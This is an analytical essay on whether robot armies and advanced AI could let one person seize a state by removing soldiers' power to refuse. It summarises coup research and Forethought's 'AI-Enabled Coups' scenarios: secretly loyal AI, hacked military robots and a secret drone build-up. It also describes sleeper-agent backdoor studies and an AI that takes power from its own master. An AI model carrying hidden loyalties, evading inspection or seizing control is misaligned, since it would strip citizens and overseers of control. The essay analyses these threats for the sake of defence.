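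Counting every soldier as a member of the coalition is a simplification. The political scientist Jessica Weeks also objects that generals and party bosses often have their own sources of power, which they would keep if the leader fell, so they depend on him less than the theory's formula assumes. Machines would depend on him more than these elites do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems their owners successfully control don't build independent power bases or defy authority out of conviction, which makes them attractive to governments that put control first.

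### Picking the winning side

Supporters also have to guess who will win. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, using 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with the more familiar views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) reports that officers said they had joined the side they expected to win, even when they agreed with the other one.

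Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0. He also prefers the government to the rebels, so staying loyal is worth an extra 2 to him whoever wins. If the rebels' chance of winning is p, joining them is worth 10p and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) + 2, so he joins them when p is above 0.6. If p is 0.7, joining is worth 7 and staying loyal is worth 5, so he joins the rebels even though he prefers the government.

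This is why coup plotters try to seize the radio station. If they announce that the whole army has joined them before it has, the announcement may lead the rest of the army to join. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Sutton's review of Singh's book describes how the bluff works.

The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 was a bluff that failed. The defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into the city. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the coup collapsed even though all the high-level officers supported it. The plotters had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank and called for resistance. When their front man appeared on television, his hands trembled. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, the KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the parliament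 building, and the coup was over on the third day.

Information can't fully explain why coups succeed or fail, though. The Strategy Bridge points to Turkey in 2016, where plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still lost. In Ghana in 1967, a coup that Singh uses to support his theory failed when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

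During the 1991 coup attempt, tank crews in Moscow had time to see how things were going and decide which side to take. A robot acts on commands that carry the right credentials, so neither a false broadcast nor a leader's trembling hands on television would change which side it served. Only the few people who held the credentials would still be guessing who would win.

### Mass armies and the vote

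Soldiers can also bargain with their rulers. In their book *Forged Through Fire*, the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that governments widened political rights when they needed ordinary people to fight. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* sets out the history. Medieval armies built around heavy cavalry didn't need masses of peasants, so power stayed with the aristocracy. Gunpowder armies needed a large infantry, so elites had to give something in return. Midway through the Second World War, a shortage of recruits pushed the American armed forces to seek out black soldiers, and after the war black voters became an increasingly valuable bloc.

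Ferejohn lists robotics, professional armies and the end of conscription among the changes that make ordinary people less important to defence. *Forged Through Fire*, quoted in a 2017 Marginal Revolution post of the same name, raises the question of whether the bargain between the propertied and everyone else will hold once the masses matter less in war.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested part of this argument using 1,371 country-years since 1817 in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the vote in 47 of them. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during wars. It had no effect on votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted. This pattern suggests that governments traded votes for wartime service. If they had mainly feared an armed revolt, the effect should have been strongest just after a war, when troops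 were back home and idle.

The same paper finds no sign that conscription protects democracies from coups. Its data don't support the claim by George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff, in his report on the Second World War that citizen-soldiers were the guarantee against a "group of schemers".

All this is about how people won the vote, and they might keep it for different reasons. The United States and Britain have not drafted anyone for more than 50 years, and neither has taken the vote away from the people it no longer drafts. Ferejohn worries about a slower decline, which would be hard to detect in data on suffrage laws.

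### When soldiers refused, and when they didn't

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which police forces, intelligence services and armies keep a government tied to the people. First, if the government badly harms the population its forces come from, an organisation as a whole can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Second, a whole force or a single member can use discretion and decline to carry out an order. Automation would weaken both, because robots have no relatives among the population.

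Security forces held back in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, when about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready, and many marchers feared a massacre. Some of the militiamen had failed to report for duty. The acting party chief in the district, Helmut Hackenberg, rang Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and told the forces to pull back.

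Nobody in Leipzig gave an order to shoot that night, so there was none to refuse. The officials had to decide without knowing whether their men would obey, and that doubt probably had some influence on their decision. They would have had less doubt if they had been commanding machines.

The best-known story about Tunisia is weaker still, because there is little evidence that President Ben Ali ever gave the order to fire that General Rachid Ammar is said to have refused. The story spread in January 2011, after police had killed scores of protesters, and a Tunisian blogger later said he had made it up. But the army, which Ben Ali had long neglected in favour of the police, did little to save him. On 14 January the head of a police anti-terrorism unit, acting on his own initiative, detained members of the president's family at the airport, and Ben Ali fled the same day. Ten years later, when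 another president suspended parliament, soldiers supported him by blocking its gates.

In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops into Beijing to enforce martial law, but his refusal made little difference. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a transcript of his trial. On 18 May Xu learned that he was to bring 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital within two days. He objected that the protests were a political movement that called for political means, and that in a crowd "good people and bad people are mixed together". He would not take part himself, saying, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

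Xu still passed the order on by telephone. The next day his fellow officers talked him into leading the troops after all, but Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to strip him of his command, according to Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*. The 38th Group Army set out without him. On 20 May crowds of residents blocked its way, which delayed the crackdown far longer than Xu had. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the centre of the city and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

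Xu was replaceable, as he told his superiors. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals also appealed against using force, and Torigian thinks they failed because the system made defying Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, feel like defying the party itself. So having robots in 1989 might not have helped Deng much. Still, one general's refusal, though a small obstacle, also shows other generals that refusing is possible, and the leadership took Xu's hesitation very seriously. News of it reached the students at once, and Yang wanted to make an example of him before anyone else wavered.

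### How often do defections decide the outcome?

It is easy to pick cases like these to suit an argument, so a larger sample helps. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. When security forces defected on a large scale, nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed.

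That figure describes odds. If a campaign's odds of success were 1 to 2 without defections, they would be 23 to 1 with them. But only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved large-scale defections. Stephan and Chenoweth also acknowledge that the data don't show whether the defections or the success came first. If Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, some defections are a result of success.

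Defection also takes several forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) find in *Disaggregating Defection* that peaceful campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent ones. Shirking is hard for a ruler to punish because a policeman who turns up late, loses the list of names or fires over people's heads hasn't openly refused an order. Robots can record where they went and what they shot at, so an operator who sympathised with the protesters would find it harder to shirk.

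Rulers have long wanted human forces that obey like machines. Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son and filled it with relatives and members of loyal tribes, who expected to lose everything if Saddam fell. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, measured how far dictators had built this kind of personal loyalty between 1946 and 2010, using signs such as private paramilitaries and promotion for personal loyalty. Large nonviolent uprisings began in only 3.8% of the years studied, and a one-standard-deviation rise in personal control cut the chance of one by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When uprisings did happen, personally loyal forces repressed them more harshly, especially in the first year, and democracy was less likely to follow.

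These are correlations, although they survived a long list of statistical checks. They are probably the closest evidence we have on forces that reliably obey one person. Such forces have also had drawbacks for dictators. Loyalists may be less competent than career officers, and the favours they receive can turn the rest of the army against the ruler. The security forces split in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011. A ruler with obedient machines might avoid both problems, since he could pick the most capable model and robot units would not resent each other.

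Dividing forces into specialised branches also seems to help rulers prevent defection. Peace Science Digest reports an estimate that the chance of defection falls from 76% to 14% when an average country goes from minimal to moderate specialisation.

Conscripts may be less of a safeguard than protesters think. Cebul and Grewal (2022) argue in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* that activists treat conscription as a sign that soldiers will refuse to fire. But *Divided loyalty*, which covers more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, did not find the restraint that researchers expected from conscript armies. Even a mistaken belief that soldiers will refuse to fire can bring people into the streets, where their numbers may protect them, but protesters would find it harder to believe this about robots.

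### Ten units and one order

A simple calculation shows what rulers might gain from machines. Suppose an order needs ten units, and each refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is:

0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The order goes through about 35% of the time. If one person controls all ten units through software, only that person decides whether to carry out the order, and it goes through 90% of the time.

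Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch each other, hear the same rumours and make the same guess about who is winning. Suppose that on four days out of five the government looks secure and each unit refuses with probability 0.025, while on the fifth it looks shaky and each refuses with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.1, but all ten units now obey about 62% of the time, because most refusals happen on the days when the government looks shaky.

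The order's chance of success also depends on whether the ruler needs every unit. Often he doesn't, because he can send others or replace a commander, as Yang did. The table shows the chance of success if he needs all ten units and if any six are enough.

| How the units decide | All ten needed | Any six will do |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 99.8% |
| Partly together | 62% | 93% |
| As one | 90% | 90% |

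A ruler who needs every unit to obey benefits if they all act alike. If he has units to spare, independent refusals do him little harm, and the danger is that all the units refuse at once. This is why Yang worried about Xu's example. It is also why, in many real situations, machines would add less than the jump from 35% to 90% implies.

Machines that share software act alike for a simpler reason. A whole AI workforce could derive from just a few systems, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out. Ten robot units might see slightly different things through their cameras, but they would all have the same rules about which orders to accept. If those rules rejected an order to fire on a crowd, all ten would reject it together, which is more than most mutinies achieve. (Designers could build in such a refusal, and a ruler who controlled the updates could take it out.)

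The figure of 90% could also rise, because a ruler can privately test an order on software in a simulation and have engineers change the program until it carries out the order. He can't rehearse a massacre with soldiers without revealing his plan to them.

People would still have to fuel, arm and repair the machines, and they could refuse too. The US Air Force counted about 168 people needed to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. But while a soldier facing a crowd knows what he is about to do, a mechanic does the same work whether the drone is going to watch a border or attack a demonstration, and may never find out which.

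### Are soldiers a check worth keeping?

Soldiers often carry out terrible orders. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told about 500 German reserve policemen that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning, who tells the story in *Ordinary Men*, estimates that 10 to 20% eventually avoided the shooting. The others killed about 1,500 people. The refusal rate was at least as high as in the worked example, but enough men remained to carry out the order.

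Soldiers restrain rulers least when the targets are people the soldiers regard as outsiders, and rulers take advantage of this. Saddam Hussein's guards were mostly Sunni Arabs, and he used them against Shia and Kurdish rebels. Replacing such men with robots would take little protection away from a hated minority, but more from a crowd that looks like the soldiers' own families.

A different objection is that commanders rarely want anything their soldiers would refuse. In a stable democracy that is true in most years, and automating the army would then make no difference to this risk. But refusals may be rare partly because commanders avoid giving orders that might provoke one, as Hackenberg may have done in Leipzig. Someone who counted only open refusals would miss such cases and underestimate what rulers might order if they knew their forces would comply.

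The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the strongest case for using machines as soldiers. A robot doesn't panic, hate the enemy or avenge a friend, so it might obey the laws of war better than people do. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. In Haditha in 2005, marines acting without orders killed 24 Iraqi civilians after a roadside bomb killed one of their own. A well-designed robot probably wouldn't have done that.

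But a robot's lack of anger or fear does not prevent crimes it is ordered to commit. The policemen at Józefów did not need anger to kill, and many felt sick. Fear can also restrain violence. Singh's interviewees said officers dislike risking their men in a fight against fellow soldiers or for a lost cause, which helps to explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. Commanders might be more willing to send robots into such fights. So machines could well reduce the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative while making it easier for a ruler to get criminal orders carried out. Which effect would be larger depends on the ruler.

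Soldiers' freedom to refuse orders can also harm democracy, because an army that can abandon a dictator can also overthrow an elected president. Egypt's generals did both, withdrawing their support from Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and removing his elected successor in 2013. Neu (2018) warns that military defections can help bring down a dictator and then get in the way of democracy. By Singh's count, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. An elected government whose robots obeyed nobody else would have much less to fear from its generals, but it would also be much harder to remove if it later refused to leave office.

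## How could control of autonomous forces become control of a state?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could gain command of forces that obey nobody else and use them to take over a country. Davidson works on how fast AI might advance and, more recently, on how people could use it to seize power, according to *46* (2025), an interview with him on the AXRP podcast.

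They extend the point about soldiers to everyone else a plotter needs, including officials and engineers. If AI systems can do all these people's work, whoever controls the AI does not need them.

### The AI that the argument assumes

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI far more capable than that of 2025. It would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it could control robots good enough to replace soldiers completely. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

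One estimate is that a single AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system by 2030, if each copy needs about as much computing power as a human brain. Software doesn't sleep, so each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, and together they would match 5 to 50 billion workers. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, so these figures could be far off. Even if they are a thousand times too high, the low end would still be 5 million workers, more than twice the size of China's army.

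AI has advanced much faster at computer work than at manual work, and the best model in the November 2026 robot test still couldn't load a washing machine. So plots that depend mainly on software may become possible before plots that need robots to do everything a soldier does.

### Loyal machines and private access

The paper argues that three things would make such AI dangerous to a state. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and other authorities. The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those the system appears to serve. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use far better AI than everyone else.

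Singular loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the armed forces buy robots in a hurry as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

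A better rule is hard to write. The rule "obey the law" doesn't help much when the president and the supreme court accuse each other of breaking it. Robots that always sided with the court would in effect give the judges an army, which they could abuse too.

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because companies use their best models for months before selling them. For example, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024 and released it in June. A three-month lead matters little at the normal pace of progress. But Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI software will make three years of progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal more than two years of normal progress.

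AI development could also become less concentrated. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and smaller developers can often match a leading model a year or two later at much lower cost. Davidson and his co-authors mention both facts but think rising costs and faster progress will probably outweigh them.

They then describe four ways to turn these advantages into armed force. One of them, a secret build-up, could start from nothing. The other three need armed forces that already use many fully autonomous machines.

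### A command structure that favours one person

A head of state or top general already has lawful authority to command autonomous forces, and could use them to take control of the state. This would require enough autonomous units to affect the outcome, and software that puts the leader's orders above everyone else's. The leader wouldn't have to trick or break anything, because the machines would be working as specified.

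Outsiders could notice much of this in advance, because parliament votes the money, companies advertise the machines, and someone has to specify whose orders they accept. But the specification might be secret, and the danger may lie in something it leaves out, as with the robots in the scenario above. Legislators could prevent this by insisting on reading the specification, and officers or engineers could do so by refusing to approve it, but they would have to act before a crisis. A judge could still declare an order illegal afterwards, but the ruling would not stop robots that weren't programmed to comply with it.

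In 2026 several tests showed one person directing groups of armed or military drones. The largest may be a Chinese army test. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, describes footage broadcast in January in which a single soldier directs 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The army chose what to film, so we can't tell how much the soldier controlled or how the drones would cope with jamming.

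None of these drones checks whether an order is legal. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote, military AI followed instructions and left its operators to judge whether those instructions were legal. That is sensible when there are many operators, but when there is only one, it comes close to singular loyalty to that operator.

### Secret loyalties

The head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to take this route, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try it. AI would already have to be doing most of the company's research, so that few people could notice what the research was for. Weapons would then have to use the company's AI systems, or others designed with their help.

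The report illustrates this with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces rigorously test their new drones and tanks but don't detect this loyalty, because Reeves's project is so far ahead that nobody else can inspect its work properly. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

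Inspections might fail because they come too late. An army examines a weapon when it buys it, but the change could have entered the company's internal systems several generations earlier. By the time of the inspection, those systems could be helping the weapon pass its tests.

Researchers have tested parts of this on a small scale. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. The following year, another Anthropic team gave a model a hidden objective and asked four groups to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Many outside inspectors would have to work under the same limits. These were deliberately simple cases, and Davidson and his co-authors thought in 2025 that it would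 be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

Outsiders would see few signs of a planned takeover, except perhaps that one company supplied almost everything and gave auditors little access. Employees could expose the plan while the company still needed them. After that, only inspectors with deep access and comparable AI of their own would have much chance of exposing it.

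Armed forces can quickly come to depend on a commercial AI model. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in a February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that his company was the first to put its models on the American government's classified cloud, and that officers had told him losing them would set their work back by 6 to 12 months, or longer. Nobody has suggested that these models are secretly loyal to anyone, and Anthropic doesn't allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. But if a supplier's models were secretly loyal to someone, armed forces that depended on them would find it hard to stop using them.

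### Hacking the forces a state already has

Someone with much better hacking tools than the defenders could try to seize machines that other people command. In the report's scenario, a president's government has centralised AI development, and only he and a few officials have access to its best cyber capabilities. When the legislature opposes him, he takes over many of the army's robots at once, disables others, and imposes martial law.

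In this scenario, the president hacks his own army because it has a sound command structure and its robots would have refused the order.

An attacker would need a big lead in hacking and a weakness that many of the machines share. Sharing the weakness makes success much more likely. Suppose an army has ten robot systems, each with a 20% chance of a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the attacker needs six of them. If the flaws are independent, the chance of getting at least six is about 0.6%. If all ten systems use the same software, so that either all of them have the flaw or none do, the chance rises to 20%.

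Davidson and colleagues expect many weapons to share the same weaknesses if one company's AI designs most of them in a hurry. Serious weaknesses were already common in 2018, when the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found them in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they had examined.

Other officials might know who had access to the best hacking tools, but the attack could come without warning. Defenders with equally good AI could find and fix the security flaws first. Human units could not be taken over this way, though they could still lose radio contact.

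Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. He expects them to become the main kind of cyberattack, but he thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up, which is one reason he worries more about biological weapons. Taking and keeping command of an army's robots would be much harder than stealing files from an office network.

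### A rapid, secret build-up

In this case, the plotter builds his own force. A head of state might misuse military procurement to equip a personal guard. The report mentions the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as an example of buying with less oversight than usual. Or the head of an AI company might build up enough industrial capacity that he could switch it to making weapons if someone challenged him.

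In the report's scenario, the company automates its own research, replaces its staff, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The company's chief executive then has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which "neutralise" key officials and patrol the capital while he declares himself head of state.

A private group could build an army quickly and in secret only if AI designed the weapons and robots made them, with hardly any people involved. Private armies are normally slow to build and hard to hide because thousands of people have to know about them. Even with few people involved, outsiders might notice the lorries, the electricity use and the orders for motors and explosives, but a company with a legitimate robot business would have an innocent explanation for most of these. The existing army could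 stop the build-up if it acted early. Competition cases would probably be too slow, since they often take years.

This looks like the hardest of the four routes in 2026. Humanoid robots are still scarce and fail at ordinary tasks. Small drones are much easier to mass-produce, as Ukraine has shown, but many people make them. Davidson and his co-authors think it would be riskier and less plausible for a company head to build a secret army directly than to dominate industry first.

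### A few battalions can be enough

A plotter could seize power even if only part of the army were robotic. Davidson and his co-authors cite three African coups carried out by tiny forces. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1964, 60 removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. None of these groups could have defeated the rest of the army. They succeeded because other units stayed out, which can happen when officers fear bloodshed, think the coup is popular, or don't understand what is happening until it is over.

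The Gabonese example also supports the opposite point, since French troops flew in and put M'Ba back in office within about two days. All three countries also had small armies and young institutions. Coups are very rare in established democracies, where officers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Robots could change those expectations. In the worked example based on Singh's research, an officer who slightly preferred the government still joined the rebels once he put their chance of winning above 60%. Suppose now that a tenth of the army is robotic and obeys the plotter. It can't beat the other nine tenths. But all of it will move on time, and nobody can talk it out of the attempt, so an officer who would have given the plotter a 40% chance might now give him 65%. He joins, and others who think as he does join as well. (If he knows that the robots'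 batteries will be flat by evening, he may decide to wait.)

The plotter could also order the robotic units to do nothing. That may be all he needs if they are the forces best able to rescue the government.

In one of the report's scenarios, which involves no robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few high-ranking plotters hack it and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over. Coup plotters have long seized radio stations for the same purpose, but here each officer hears the false news privately from a source he trusts. The plot would fail if enough officers checked with each other. In Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan discredited the plotters' version of events with a video call to a television presenter.

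### The slower route through elected office

A leader who already holds office may not need robotic forces to take control of the state. Davidson and his co-authors describe a head of state who centralises AI development in the name of national security and keeps the best systems for himself. The systems help his party win landslides, watch the population and pick opponents to prosecute. They also carry out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, which he blames on a foreign power. He invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature with little resistance.

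Some of the story's less dramatic mechanisms are more convincing than the cyberattack. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. A tax office that can audit one return in a hundred has to choose its cases carefully. With cheap AI, it could audit every return from every opposition donor, and each audit might be lawful on its own.

Voters could also lose power if the government no longer needed their taxes. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil tend to be less accountable, because they don't depend on taxing ordinary people. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might become less accountable too.

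Civil servants can slow a leader down, which gives him a reason to replace them. In another of the report's scenarios, a popular president has AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch that prioritise his directives and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead. A president who has done this is well placed to insist that the army's robots prioritise his orders too. Democratic backsliding can therefore lead to a command structure that favours one person, who may then not need a coup.

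Almost everything on this route happens in public, but that may not help opponents stop it. Each measure has a respectable purpose, such as saving money or answering an emergency, and opponents have to explain why this one goes too far. Venezuela, Hungary and Poland all lost checks on power in this way without any advanced AI. Backsliding can also be reversed. Poland's governing party spent eight years weakening the courts, yet it lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office. That transfer of power still depended on officials counting votes honestly and police obeying the winners, and a leader who controlled autonomous forces could more easily refuse to leave.

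This route requires less from technology than any other because it begins with powers the leader already has. It also has the most precedents.

### Amodei and the ten million drones

Part of an essay Amodei published on 26 January 2026 deals with the use of AI to seize power. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each run by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful AI. Such a swarm might defeat any army, and could also suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

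His "main fear" about these weapons is that, with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including by implication his own. He still wants democracies to have AI weapons because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He suggests bodies outside the executive branch might have to help oversee the weapons.

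Amodei answers several objections. He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with much better AI, because it might use that AI to find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Other countries could build their own drones, but he argues that they would need equally powerful AI to match the attacker's numbers and quality. His most important point here is that even if several powers balanced each other, each could still use its drones to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

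On 7 March, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported the widely known version of Dario Amodei's warning, without saying where he gave it. He had already used the 10-million figure in his February interview with CBS, which took place hours after the Trump administration cut Anthropic off, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

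His words in the interview were milder than the headline. He described ten million drones "all coordinated by one person or a small set of people" and said that concentrating power so much "doesn't work". But he added, "It doesn't mean we shouldn't have this fleet." He said America might need one if its adversaries had one, and that it should first settle "who is holding the button and who can say no".

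Amodei has commercial interests at stake. His company, Anthropic, sells AI to the American government, and the limits on chip sales to China that he recommends would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. These interests are a good reason to check his argument, but they don't make it wrong. Davidson and his co-authors made much the same argument nine months earlier.

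Other critics think Amodei understates his own responsibility. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race in AI as beyond anyone's control, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* makes a similar complaint and accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than he is. Nonzero took Anthropic's side against the government's "bullying" but warned readers not to expect one company's policy to protect them from what an army with AI might do. That warning seems right, since Amodei himself pointed out that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and he told CBS that Congress should set the limits in the long run.

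### Musk's robot army

Elon Musk raised the question of private ownership in October 2025, when he told Tesla investors that he was uneasy about building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. He meant Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and feared that shareholders might remove him after he had built it. He said he didn't want complete control, and that his voting share should be small enough that shareholders could fire him if he went insane. Two weeks later, they approved a pay package that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company. The package's targets include delivering a million robots.

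Optimus is meant for factories and homes, and "army" was probably a vivid word for a large number. Musk also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, since he was asking for shares. Still, a company that can send new software to a million robots has some control over them long after it has sold them. In Musk's account, Tesla's shareholders were the people who could restrain whoever was in charge of that software. They have a financial stake in the robots' success, and most citizens of the countries where the robots will work have no shareholder vote.

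In 2022 Musk, who controls the private satellite network Starlink, turned down a Ukrainian request to switch it on around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Even people who agree with that military decision may find it strange that a private owner made it. DroneXL reports that his rocket company, SpaceX, has since entered a secret Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that take spoken orders.

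Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can cope with AI companies, because it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that the companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately. Such a promise would cover a warehouse of armed drones, but it is less clear how it would apply to a million unarmed humanoid robots that could use rifles after a software update.

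### Would anyone be able to stop it?

Armies usually adopt new machines slowly and openly. Even Ukraine, fighting for its survival, took two years to build up its fleet of ground robots. A legislature would have time to object, but the robots would have been bought to deter an enemy, and legislators could learn little from looking at them about who can command them all at once. A war could also leave less time to object. Davidson and his co-authors expect people to dismiss warnings about coups as speculative when a rival seems to be pulling ahead.

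Machines also need human support, so people who can't stop a coup on the first night may still defeat it within a week by withholding that support. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, and the government fled after much of the German army's leadership refused to fight them. Workers then went on strike, cutting off the city's water, gas and electricity, and many civil servants ignored the new rulers. Wolfgang Kapp, who had declared himself chancellor, gave up after four days.

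Davidson and his co-authors think AI workers could make strikes like this useless. That would take machines that can run waterworks, banks and railways as well as guns, which would come much later than machines that can carry out a coup. Between those two stages, a plotter might be able to seize a capital with robots but fail to govern it. He could still do enormous harm in the few days before the coup failed, and he could threaten the strikers one by one, which Kapp couldn't do.

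Rival forces are probably the best protection for now. A plotter who controls some of the army's robots still faces the rest of the army, the police, regional governments and perhaps foreign troops. As long as no company is far ahead in AI, he also faces people with AI of their own. The two best models in November's robot test came from different companies, which is weak evidence against a monopoly.

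Mowshowitz doubts that such a balance would last once AI is much more capable. People keep each other in check partly because each person can be in only one place, grows old, and has trouble coordinating with others. Copies of one AI model have none of these limits. If the army, the police and the opposition all relied on versions of the same model, they might look like rivals and still fail in the same way.

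A plotter also has to trust his machines. In a remark broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. An AI system might help someone seize power while pursuing its own aims, and Davidson and his co-authors accept that such a coup could succeed until the AI took power from its supposed master. This risk might deter a cautious general, but it won't deter someone who believes that his systems are loyal or who expects a rival to move first.

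The danger to everyone else is greater in this case. To avoid leaks, the plotter would have kept his plans from the engineers most likely to notice that something was wrong with the AI, and he might have replaced those engineers with the AI.

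## Could cheap robots spread power instead of concentrating it?

A plotter with a robot army would have a harder time if his opponents could build robots too. George Orwell argued in 1945 that expensive, complicated weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despots, while cheap, simple ones such as rifles help ordinary people fight back. A small attack drone costs about as much as a good rifle, and a hobbyist can assemble one at home. But a few very large industries make its motors, chips and sensors, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

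### How drones help the weaker side

Ukraine had about seven drone makers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2024, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*. By 2026 they could produce up to 5 million first-person-view drones a year, the institute's Cat Buchatskiy says in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Many founders came from software companies and had never made a weapon. Soldiers take the drones apart near the front and rebuild them with different radios, because manufacturers can't predict which frequencies the Russians will jam.

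Russia has more soldiers and more money than Ukraine, yet its gains have been small and have come with heavy losses. The Straits Times attributes this partly to the number of drones, which let defenders see and attack from a safe distance. Valeriy Borovyk, who founded a Ukrainian drone company, says in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, "Any country can do what we are doing to a bigger country."

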